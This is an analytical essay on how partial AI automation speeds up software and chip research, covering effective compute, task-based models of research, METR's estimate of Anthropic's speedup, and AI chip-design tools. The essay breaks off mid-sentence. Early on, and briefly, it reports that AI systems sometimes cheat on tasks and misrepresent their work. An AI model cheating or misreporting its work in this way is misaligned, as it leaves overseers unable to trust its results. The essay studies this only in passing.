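# Software and hardware research feedback loops before full AI automation

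## Effective compute and the two research loops

In AI research feedback loops, AI systems do part of the work that makes later AI systems better. For example, a language model takes part in one such loop when it writes the code for a machine-learning experiment, and a program takes part in another when it helps an engineer lay out the circuits of a new processor. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form, in which a machine could design and build a better machine, which would then build a better one in turn. Much of the writing since then starts from the point where AI does all of the research.

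AI developers have not reached full automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and need people to step in. While people and machines share the work, both software and chip research can speed up. Software research aims to improve algorithms, training data and code, while chip research aims to develop processors that do more computation for the same money. Comparing the two requires a common unit.

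### Effective compute

"Compute" is the field's word for the computation that chips perform, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, the amount of AI capability or AI work that a given amount of computation yields. If a new training method reaches the old result with half the operations, software efficiency has doubled and every chip counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the same idea: better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in the field.)

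Physical computation splits again, into the money that a developer spends and the computation that each dollar buys, which is hardware price-performance. That gives

effective compute = software efficiency × hardware price-performance × spending on computation.

Tom Davidson used this formula in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to model how fast AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

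Suppose that over some period researchers find algorithms that get three times as much out of each operation, new chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and developers double their spending. Effective compute rises by a factor of 3 × 1.4 × 2 = 8.4. Because the factors multiply, their contributions are best compared in doublings. Software contributes about 1.6 doublings, spending 1 and chips 0.5, so software accounts for roughly half of the growth, spending a third and chips a sixth.

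The software and chip figures in the example are close to recent yearly rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that algorithms improve roughly fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues gave a figure of about threefold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). For chips, the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until the middle of 2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a comparison over a single year can overstate or understate hardware progress depending on the year chosen.

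Spending has grown much faster than in the example. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying the three rates implies that effective compute grows by a factor of about 16 a year, a rough figure because the estimates cover different periods.

Software efficiency is the hardest of the three factors to measure. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but this overstates software progress because it also reflects cheaper chips and economic forces such as competition between sellers. They reached the threefold figure for algorithms only after restricting the sample to open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

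The formula also treats the factors as independent, which is not quite true. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small gains at low compute. Some of the past decade's gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on the growth in chips, so software progress on a fixed set of chips could be slower than the historical record suggests.

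The formula is also ambiguous about whose computation it counts. Davidson's version describes the largest single training run, which a company can enlarge by moving chips over from other uses. In 2023 he thought that the share of the world's AI computation going to the largest run could still grow a thousandfold or more, though he expected this room for growth to shrink by 2030. The compute stock, meaning all the AI chips installed and running, grows only when factories deliver more chips.

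### From an AI tool to more effective compute

The software loop can improve AI models without new chips. For example, a team at an AI company might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, to write its experiment code. The agent works faster than the engineers did, so the team tests more ideas each month and finds a better training method. The company uses that method to train its next model on chips it already owns, and gets either a more capable model for the same computation or an equally capable one for less. It then uses the new model as its coding agent.

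Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways that better software can add to a company's research effort. If a model needs less compute to run, the company can run proportionally more copies on the same hardware. If training becomes more efficient, the company gets a more capable model instead of more copies. Converting that added capability into a number of extra researchers requires assuming a fixed rate of exchange between capability and headcount, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Existing estimates of how AI software research responds to effort use training efficiency, so they measure the kind of gain that is harder to convert into research work.

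Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the simplest account of the loop, in which research is already fully automated. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Under partial automation, the extra copies help only with the tasks that AI can do, and the number of people available for the remaining tasks does not change.

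In the hardware loop, engineers use AI tools at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, or ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The tools speed up design work or simulations, so the engineers develop faster chips or better manufacturing processes sooner. Factories adopt these improvements and make the new chips. AI companies buy them and get more computation per dollar, which they use to train larger models and run more copies. Some of those copies then work on improving chips.

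A better algorithm can run on every chip a company owns, but better chips help only with later purchases. Suppose a company owns 100 units of computation and this year's budget would have bought 50 more. If new chips have 1.4 times the price-performance, the budget buys 70 units instead, and the company ends the year with 170 units, 13% more than the 150 it would have had. An algorithm that is 1.4 times as efficient makes all 150 units equivalent to 210. The gain from better chips approaches the full factor of 1.4 only as new purchases make up most of the stock.

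### Chip technology, chip production and spending

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two hardware feedback loops. The chip-technology loop improves the quality of chips. In its central case, AI does the cognitive research work at firms like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the number of factories does not increase. The chip-production loop increases the quantity of chips, with AI and robots mining the materials and building and running the factories. If strong enough, each loop could contribute to its own kind of intelligence explosion, the paper's term for very fast AI-driven progress. The two loops overlap somewhat, since a better process can also let an existing factory make more chips.

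The chip-technology loop is the hardware counterpart of the software loop because it is the only hardware loop that runs through research. It raises hardware price-performance, while expanding chip production mainly helps developers turn larger budgets into more chips. With more factories, a developer that doubles its budget can get close to twice as many chips. In a shortage, the extra spending would push up the price instead.

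Chan and colleagues define hardware advances as gains in both the quality and the quantity of computing hardware. They give software priority in the near term partly because hardware gains typically wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. That timeline is right for new factories but too slow for chip research. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, although building up a large stock of the new chips takes many months. A forecaster who applies construction times to all hardware advances will therefore underrate chip research.

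In the spending loop, AI companies use revenue from their products to buy more chips, which let them run more AI and train better models that earn more. This could in principle continue for years without any improvement in algorithms or chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat this loop as an economic channel alongside the technological one that links fields of research. They find that the two reinforce each other because higher output also funds further research.

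According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such growth may not all come from the feedback loop. Davidson noted in 2023 that AI companies can fund expansion by reinvesting revenue or by attracting outside investors with impressive demonstrations, and strictly only the reinvested revenue is part of the loop.

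Algorithms and chips were already improving quickly when people did nearly all of the research, with budgets that rose every year. The software loop's contribution to a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency is therefore only the part that would not have happened without AI's help.

### What "before full automation" means

Timeline modelers use effective compute to estimate when AI will be able to do a given share of tasks. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a training run of 10³² FLOP produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counts the FLOP as if the run used 2020 algorithms. The second run is 10,000 times as large as the first, so developers would need between four and five successive 8.4-fold gains, like the one in the example, to get from one to the other.

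Davidson was uncertain about the 10,000 figure and thought anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested a gap of about 100,000, while comparisons of brain size with intelligence in people and animals suggested about 100. The framework also assumes that the present approach to AI would reach full automation with enough computation, and it does not treat training data as a separate input.

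AI can "readily automate" a task only if two conditions hold, and a laboratory demonstration is not enough to meet either. Organisations must find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and be able to do so within a year if they make it a priority. There must also be enough computation to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the task.

Partial automation is the period when AI does some but not all of a field's tasks. The fraction it does is the field's automation share. Davidson assumed that AI research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the rest of the economy, so when AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do, for instance, 40% of those in software and chip research. The shares for software and chip research can also differ, so software research might be 80% automated when chip research is 20% automated.

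### Three meanings of "stronger"

People who call one loop stronger than the other may have any of three questions in mind:

- Which loop acts first?
- Which loop adds more effective compute within a given number of years?
- Which loop brings AI progress closer to self-sustaining acceleration?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the feedback loop in software to come first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, AI companies hold the data on their own workflows, and a new model takes about three months to train. Much chip knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, so there is less data to train an AI on, and testing an idea requires physical experiments. These reasons support the expected order but not any estimate of how large each effect will be.

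How much a loop adds to effective compute depends on how long it runs and how fast the technology was already improving. Suppose that, without AI's help, software efficiency would triple in a year and chips would improve by a factor of 1.4. AI that makes software progress 10% faster adds about 12% to effective compute by the end of the year. Making chip progress 10% faster adds about 3%, even if every new chip is available immediately. To match the software gain, AI would have to make chip progress about a third faster. That favours software over a short period, but the calculation assumes that the underlying pace of each field stays constant. Over ten years, progress slows more in the field where new ideas run out sooner.

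Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs. Chan and colleagues take this definition from the economist Tom Cunningham and others, who list human labour and training compute among the outside inputs. Which inputs count as outside depends on the model. If a modeller holds the chip supply fixed, software progress alone has to sustain the acceleration. If the model includes chip research, AI also helps produce new chips, so software progress that was insufficient on its own may be enough.

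Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. (Forethought is the research organisation that published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.) These are rough judgements about the time after full automation, so they don't directly apply to partial automation. The loops Forethought considers more likely to sustain acceleration are also the ones it expects to start later.

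Delays most directly affect which loop acts first. The returns to research matter more for the other two questions, which can also have different answers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their 2026 paper, that when the feedback is only just strong enough for growth to keep speeding up, many decades may pass before growth becomes explosive. Automating chip research could push the economy over that threshold and still add little effective compute in the first few years.

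## How automating some tasks speeds up research

When AI takes over part of a field's work, the people who did that part move to the rest. The resulting speedup depends on how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Most models of the software and hardware loops treat research as many small tasks, such as writing experiment code or choosing which idea to test, and assume AI does a share f of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes the version that the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues used to study AI and economic growth and applies it to AI research.

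### Research as a bundle of tasks

The simplest version has two inputs. Human labour, L, is the number of researchers, who divide their time evenly among the tasks AI cannot do. AI labour, C, is the work AI systems can do on the other tasks, measured by how many researchers would be needed to do the same work. It rises when a company runs AI on more chips or when its models need less computation for each task.

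Tom Davidson's 2023 report, whose full version is the *Takeoff speeds report*, combines the two by multiplication:

research input = C^f × L^(1−f)

This formula, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, leaves out a factor that depends only on f. At f = 0 people do all the research, and at f = 1 AI does. In between, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research input by f%. If AI does half of the tasks, a company has to quadruple its AI labour to double its research input.

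In the Cobb-Douglas form, research input grows without limit as AI labour increases, even if AI does only a tenth of the tasks. That is hard to believe of a laboratory where AI only cleans data. Davidson used this form because it is easy to analyse, and said that it leaves out bottlenecks.

### When the remaining tasks hold research back

A team that can write code a hundred times as fast still has to decide which experiments to run. Modellers account for this with the elasticity of substitution, θ, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At θ = 1, the model takes the Cobb-Douglas form. As θ approaches 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so the slowest task limits the speed of the whole. Models of AI research usually put θ between 0 and 1.

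Each task that AI does receives C/f of AI labour, and each remaining task receives L/(1−f) of human labour. Combining the tasks with a fixed θ gives

research input = [f^(1/θ) × C^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) × L^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Let η be the percentage by which research input rises when AI labour rises by 1%. It equals the AI term's share of the sum in the square brackets. Dividing that sum by the AI term, and writing x for (1−f)/f, gives

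η = 1 / (1 + x^(1/θ) × (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

With θ = 0.5, this simplifies to η = 1 / (1 + x² × C/L). Suppose AI does half the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as people do. Then x = 1 and η = 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 0.5 in the Cobb-Douglas form. Doubling AI labour would raise research input by about 5% instead of 41%.

If AI does 90% of the tasks (f = 0.9) and AI labour is still ten times human labour, η is about 0.89, close to the Cobb-Douglas value. People now concentrate on a tenth of the tasks, so each of their tasks gets about as much labour as each of AI's. If AI labour grows to a hundred times human labour while f stays the same, each AI task gets far more labour than each human task, and η falls to about 0.45.

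| AI's share of tasks (f) | AI labour ÷ human labour | η with θ = 0.5 | η, Cobb-Douglas | Research input with θ = 0.5 (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.96 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 0.966 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.966 | 95 |

The formula holds only while there is enough AI labour for the automated tasks, which requires f to be at most C/(L+C). Above that, there is so little AI labour per task that people go back to doing some of these tasks. Research input is then C + L, as Tadepalli shows.

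At f = 0.5, the step from ten to a hundred times human labour barely changes research input. It is approaching a ceiling of 4. For θ below 1, the ceiling is (1−f)^(−1/(1−θ)) times what people could do alone, however much AI labour there is:

| AI's share of tasks | Ceiling, θ near 0 | Ceiling, θ = 0.5 | Ceiling, θ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
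| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |

When θ is near 0, automating half of the tasks at best doubles research input, because people have twice as much time for the other half. A higher θ raises this limit because a team can partly make up for scarce human judgement with more AI work, for example by running many more experiments instead of thinking longer about which ones to run. Parallel research efforts partly duplicate each other, so four times the research input yields less than four times the progress.

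The value of θ is a weak point in these estimates. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, an Epoch AI model of how AI automation affects the economy, and allows a range of 0 to 0.83. Similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. These models draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to how easily coding replaces judgement in a laboratory. If AI does half of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as humans, η is 0.19 at θ = 0.61 and 0.38 at θ = 0.83. Both are well below the Cobb-Douglas value, but by very different amounts.

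### How fast automation has to advance

Automating a fixed share f of tasks gives a one-off gain. As AI labour grows, research input approaches its ceiling for that f, η falls towards zero, and further AI labour adds almost nothing. More AI labour can keep raising research input only if AI also takes over more tasks.

In their 2026 model of fields of research that feed into one another, Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not stop growth from becoming explosive if task automation advances fast enough. The formula for η gives a rough idea of the speed needed, since η stays constant only if x shrinks in proportion to (C/L)^(1−θ). Once AI does most of the tasks, x is nearly the same as the share left to people, so that share has to fall at least 1−θ times as fast as AI labour per researcher grows.

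With θ = 0.5, if AI labour per researcher quadruples every year, the share of tasks left to people has to halve every year to keep η constant. In the last two rows of the first table, AI labour rises from ten to a hundred times human labour, and f has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.966 to keep η at 0.89. Another tenfold increase in AI labour would require an f of about 0.989.

A lower θ makes the condition stricter, because the tasks left to people then slow the work more. The condition is also harder to meet if AI automates the hardest tasks last. Going from 90% to 97% of tasks automated may take longer than going from 50% to 90%.

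### Software research and chip research as bundles

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson allows for the fact that chip research needs physical experiments while software research is entirely virtual. He gives physical equipment no share of software research. In chip research he assumes that equipment does 30% of the tasks, and that people or AI do the other 70%:

research input for chips = K^0.3 × (C^f × L^(1−f))^0.7

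Here K is the amount of equipment. A 1% rise in AI labour raises research input by only 0.7 × f%. If AI does half of the thinking in both fields, doubling AI labour raises research input by 41% in software and 27% in chips.

The 30% is a rough figure from data on research spending in general, where labour's share is between 65% and 90% depending on how one counts certain costs. The 30% also covers physical work by people, which Davidson counts as work by equipment for simplicity.

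Bottlenecks would widen the gap between the fields. Suppose that θ = 0.5 applies to equipment too and the stock of equipment does not grow. If equipment did 30% of the tasks, chip research input could reach at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its starting level, even if AI did all of the thinking and supplied unlimited labour. If equipment did 10% of the tasks, the limit would be 10 times the starting level. Chip companies could raise the limit by buying more equipment, but that takes money and time.

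The comparison may overstate software's advantage because it doesn't count the computation used for experiments as an input to software research. Davidson acknowledges that running experiments might be an essential task in AI research, one that computers already do. If so, the computation available for experiments would limit software research much as equipment limits chip research.

Davidson also estimated how much automation it would take for growth in AI labour to add more to research input than growth in human investment. He assumed that AI labour would grow at a continuous rate of about 100% a year, and human investment at 25% in software research and 17% in chip research. In the Cobb-Douglas form, AI labour overtakes human investment at f = 0.25 in software, since 0.25 × 100% = 25%. The threshold in chip research is also about 0.25, since 0.7 × 0.25 × 100% = 17.5%. The two thresholds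 match by coincidence. Equipment weakens the effect of AI on chip research, which raises the threshold, but slower growth in human investment lowers it.

He thought that bottlenecks would raise the software figure to about 0.35, but it could be much higher. With θ = 0.5 and ten times as much AI labour as human labour, η does not reach 0.25 until AI does about 65% of the tasks. This calculation counts only the effect of adding AI labour, and a rising f would also add to research input. Even so, the 25% threshold holds only if tasks substitute for each other fairly easily or AI labour is still scarce.

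The time people spend checking results can also limit the speedup. In the task model, checking is another task, and people may have to keep doing it after AI has taken over the work. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks in a field, but checking each result takes a person a quarter of the time the task used to take. People then still do the equivalent of 40% of the original work, the 20% that AI cannot do plus another 20% in checks. The effective f falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and with θ = 0.5 the ceiling on research input drops from 25 times to about 6 times.

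The need to check AI's work probably also slows software research less than hardware research. A program can run automatic tests on new code in minutes, and a small training run gives some evidence on a new algorithm. Chip engineers can check many designs in simulation, but some questions about materials and manufacturing need a physical experiment. Software's advantage is weaker where mistakes are hard to see, such as in deciding whether a gain in a small experiment will persist in a much larger training run. Estimating the difference between the fields would require data on how many hours researchers in each spend checking AI's work.

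### More tasks, or the same tasks with less compute

Better AI can enter the task model through f, by doing tasks that earlier systems could not, or through C, by doing the same tasks with less compute. Tadepalli calls the first gain capability and the second efficiency. Davidson's 2023 model also had both channels, but Tadepalli derives the condition each must meet for the software loop to sustain itself.

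If a new model writes better code with the same compute, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, though most people would call the model more capable. This assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so an AI that does a task very well is equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower price. Compute here means the compute used to run finished models, not to train them.

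Many earlier models of the software loop measured all research in a single unit, so enough weak researchers could always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption is wrong about people, it is probably also wrong about copies of an AI that cannot do certain tasks at all.

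Whether more efficient AI or more automation helps research more depends on what is scarce. Suppose θ = 0.5 and there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. If AI does half of the tasks (f = 0.5), doubling its efficiency raises research input by 5%, while raising f to 0.6 raises it by 40%. If AI already does 90% of the tasks, doubling its efficiency raises research input by 80%, while raising f to 0.95 adds almost nothing because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

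Tadepalli's main result is that, with fixed chips and a fixed number of researchers, the software loop needs gains in both efficiency and capability to keep accelerating. Each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling that people's tasks place on research input. With efficiency gains alone, research runs into that ceiling. Without them, more capable AI takes over more tasks but has no more labour to do them with, and new ideas become harder to find faster than research input grows.

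Tadepalli tests whether recent progress is fast enough by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research staff at frontier AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to a pooled estimate that relies on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark has fallen. Research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the 1 that the efficiency condition requires.

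Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do all tasks shorter than its horizon and none longer, and uses the human completion times for METR's 96 tasks to estimate how much research work falls at each task length. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

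About 46% of the growth in the horizon comes from better software and the rest from more compute. The software improvements alone would cut the share of work left to people by about 69% a year. The capability condition requires a cut of only about 28% a year, which gives a ratio of 3.45, far above 1.

I would put much less weight on the 3.45 than on the 1.07.

The capability figure depends on METR's tasks resembling the real spread of research work, and they may not. With the compute part included, the same assumptions imply that the share of long research tasks left to people has been falling by more than 90% a year. That is hard to reconcile with companies where AI writes most of the code but people still have to step in. A model also fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, so someone has to find the failures.

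Tadepalli then varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, with published estimates differing by a factor of about ten. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

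This is compatible with the *Takeoff speeds report*, in which a shortage of compute to run AI almost never delays automation. Davidson asked whether there would be enough AI labour to replace the people doing a task, and there usually is, because research fields employ relatively few people. Tadepalli asks a different question, whether AI labour can keep growing fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. A company could have enough AI labour to take over every task it can automate, and its progress could still slow down afterwards.

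Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed because chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods that most concern people worried about an intelligence explosion. But AI labour in the model is efficiency multiplied by the compute that runs AI researchers, so doubling that compute adds as much AI labour as doubling efficiency. If efficiency is the weaker side of the software loop, better chips would help where the loop is most likely to fall short. They would also allow larger training runs. The calibration leaves out this effect by excluding the 54% of time-horizon growth that came from compute.

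## How much AI now speeds up software and chip research

The task model converts an automation share into a speedup, but both still need measuring. AI companies publish figures on their own software research, and in November 2026 METR released an outside estimate for Anthropic. The evidence on chip research comes from individual tools, most of them tested on a single stage of the work.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

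From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

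Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from a benchmark index. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to combine each model's results on many tests into a single score, and METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

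The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. One possible reason is that Anthropic improved unusually slowly before late 2025 and then caught up. METR lists that slow period among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

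Benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that a program can check. Salvaggio argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that companies now train models directly on such tasks, so scores can rise without a matching gain in research ability. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents managed the engineering but made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

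METR's factor of two describes the overall pace of model improvement, which depends on training compute as well as software, so it isn't a rate of software progress. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If Anthropic's compute grew at the usual frontier rate, and each doubling of effective compute added the same amount to the index, all of the acceleration would have had to come from software. With the yearly rates given earlier (3.5-fold for spending, 1.49-fold for chips and threefold for software), doubling the total pace would require software efficiency to grow about 47-fold a year, which is hard to believe. More likely, some of the gain came from training on tasks like those in benchmarks, or the index doesn't rise evenly with effective compute.

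### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess, which it calls subjective, is that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that these could explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

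Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

New training methods can also speed up progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers could have used AI to build those models faster, but much of the acceleration would still come from the new training method.

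If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2/1.2). With the 80% held fixed, METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 for the pace give AI speedups of about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic declined a few of its data requests. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned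 by Anthropic.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress have risen over the year. In April 2026, it said the effect was well short of a sustained doubling of its pace. Its public risk report in August still put the speedup below 2x. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2x, with the possibility that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied 1.97x. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

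### Why the share of code is not the speedup

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. The resulting speedup in research can be much smaller than fivefold, because researchers also do work other than coding and spend time checking the AI's code. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI writes 80% of the code. If the AI's code takes none of her time, she finishes the same work in 60% of the time, a speedup of 1.67. If checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it used to, the speedup is 1.25. If checking takes as long as writing did, there is no speedup.

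The volume of code is more informative because it also reflects how researchers use the time they save. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that eight times as much code would raise research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and code and other work combine in the Cobb-Douglas form.

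This result hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution, unlike the examples in the task model. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they must code about 23 times as fast, and the hours they free raise their research output 2.75-fold. With an elasticity of 2, they spend more time coding, so AI needs to make coding only about five times as fast, and research output rises 2.9-fold. Kwa found that very low elasticities don't fit the data. With an elasticity of zero, faster coding could at most double the amount of code.

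The calculation still assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though with only ten developers the plausible range was 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa gets a gain of between 1.8 and 2.1 after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with important code than with routine code. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a viewer for a project's task list, which adds little to research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

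If researchers get 2.5 times as much done, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, the 2.5-fold gain in labour makes progress about 1.65 times as fast. That is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's assessment, but the agreement is partly luck. Kwa's data come from the second quarter of 2026, while METR's estimate is for October. Kwa's figure also relies on a guess that coding took half of researchers' time, and METR's on its judgement that AI supplied 80% of the acceleration.

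People's own estimates of the speedup are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

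There is good reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them 20% of the time. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is better evidence about self-reports than about current AI. METR later tried to repeat it but did not get reliable data because developers no longer wanted to work without AI (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work.

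In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If AI did nothing outside that 26%, then under the task model with θ = 0.5, research input could rise to at most about 1.8 times its level without AI, however many copies of Claude Anthropic ran. But AI also helps with tasks that people lead, so 26% is probably too low an estimate of the automation share f, while the share of code written by AI is too high.

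OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* described an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Agents' ability to complete longer tasks is evidence of greater automation, but it doesn't show how much sooner OpenAI gets a better model.

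### AI at each stage of chip research

Before a factory makes a new AI chip, engineers design its architecture and circuits, verify the design and lay it out. Other engineers develop the manufacturing process. AI tools exist for all of this work. Most of the results below date from 2021 to 2025, so the tools in use in late 2026 may be better.

Chip architects use slow simulators to test choices such as how many arithmetic units a chip has, how much memory goes next to them and how data moves between the two. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021), Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues trained a model on records of past simulations and used it to propose new designs. For a single application, it needed 93% less simulation time than methods that simulate throughout the search, and its designs performed about 1.5 times as well. The researchers compared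 it with other search programs in simulation, so the result doesn't show how much time it would save human architects.

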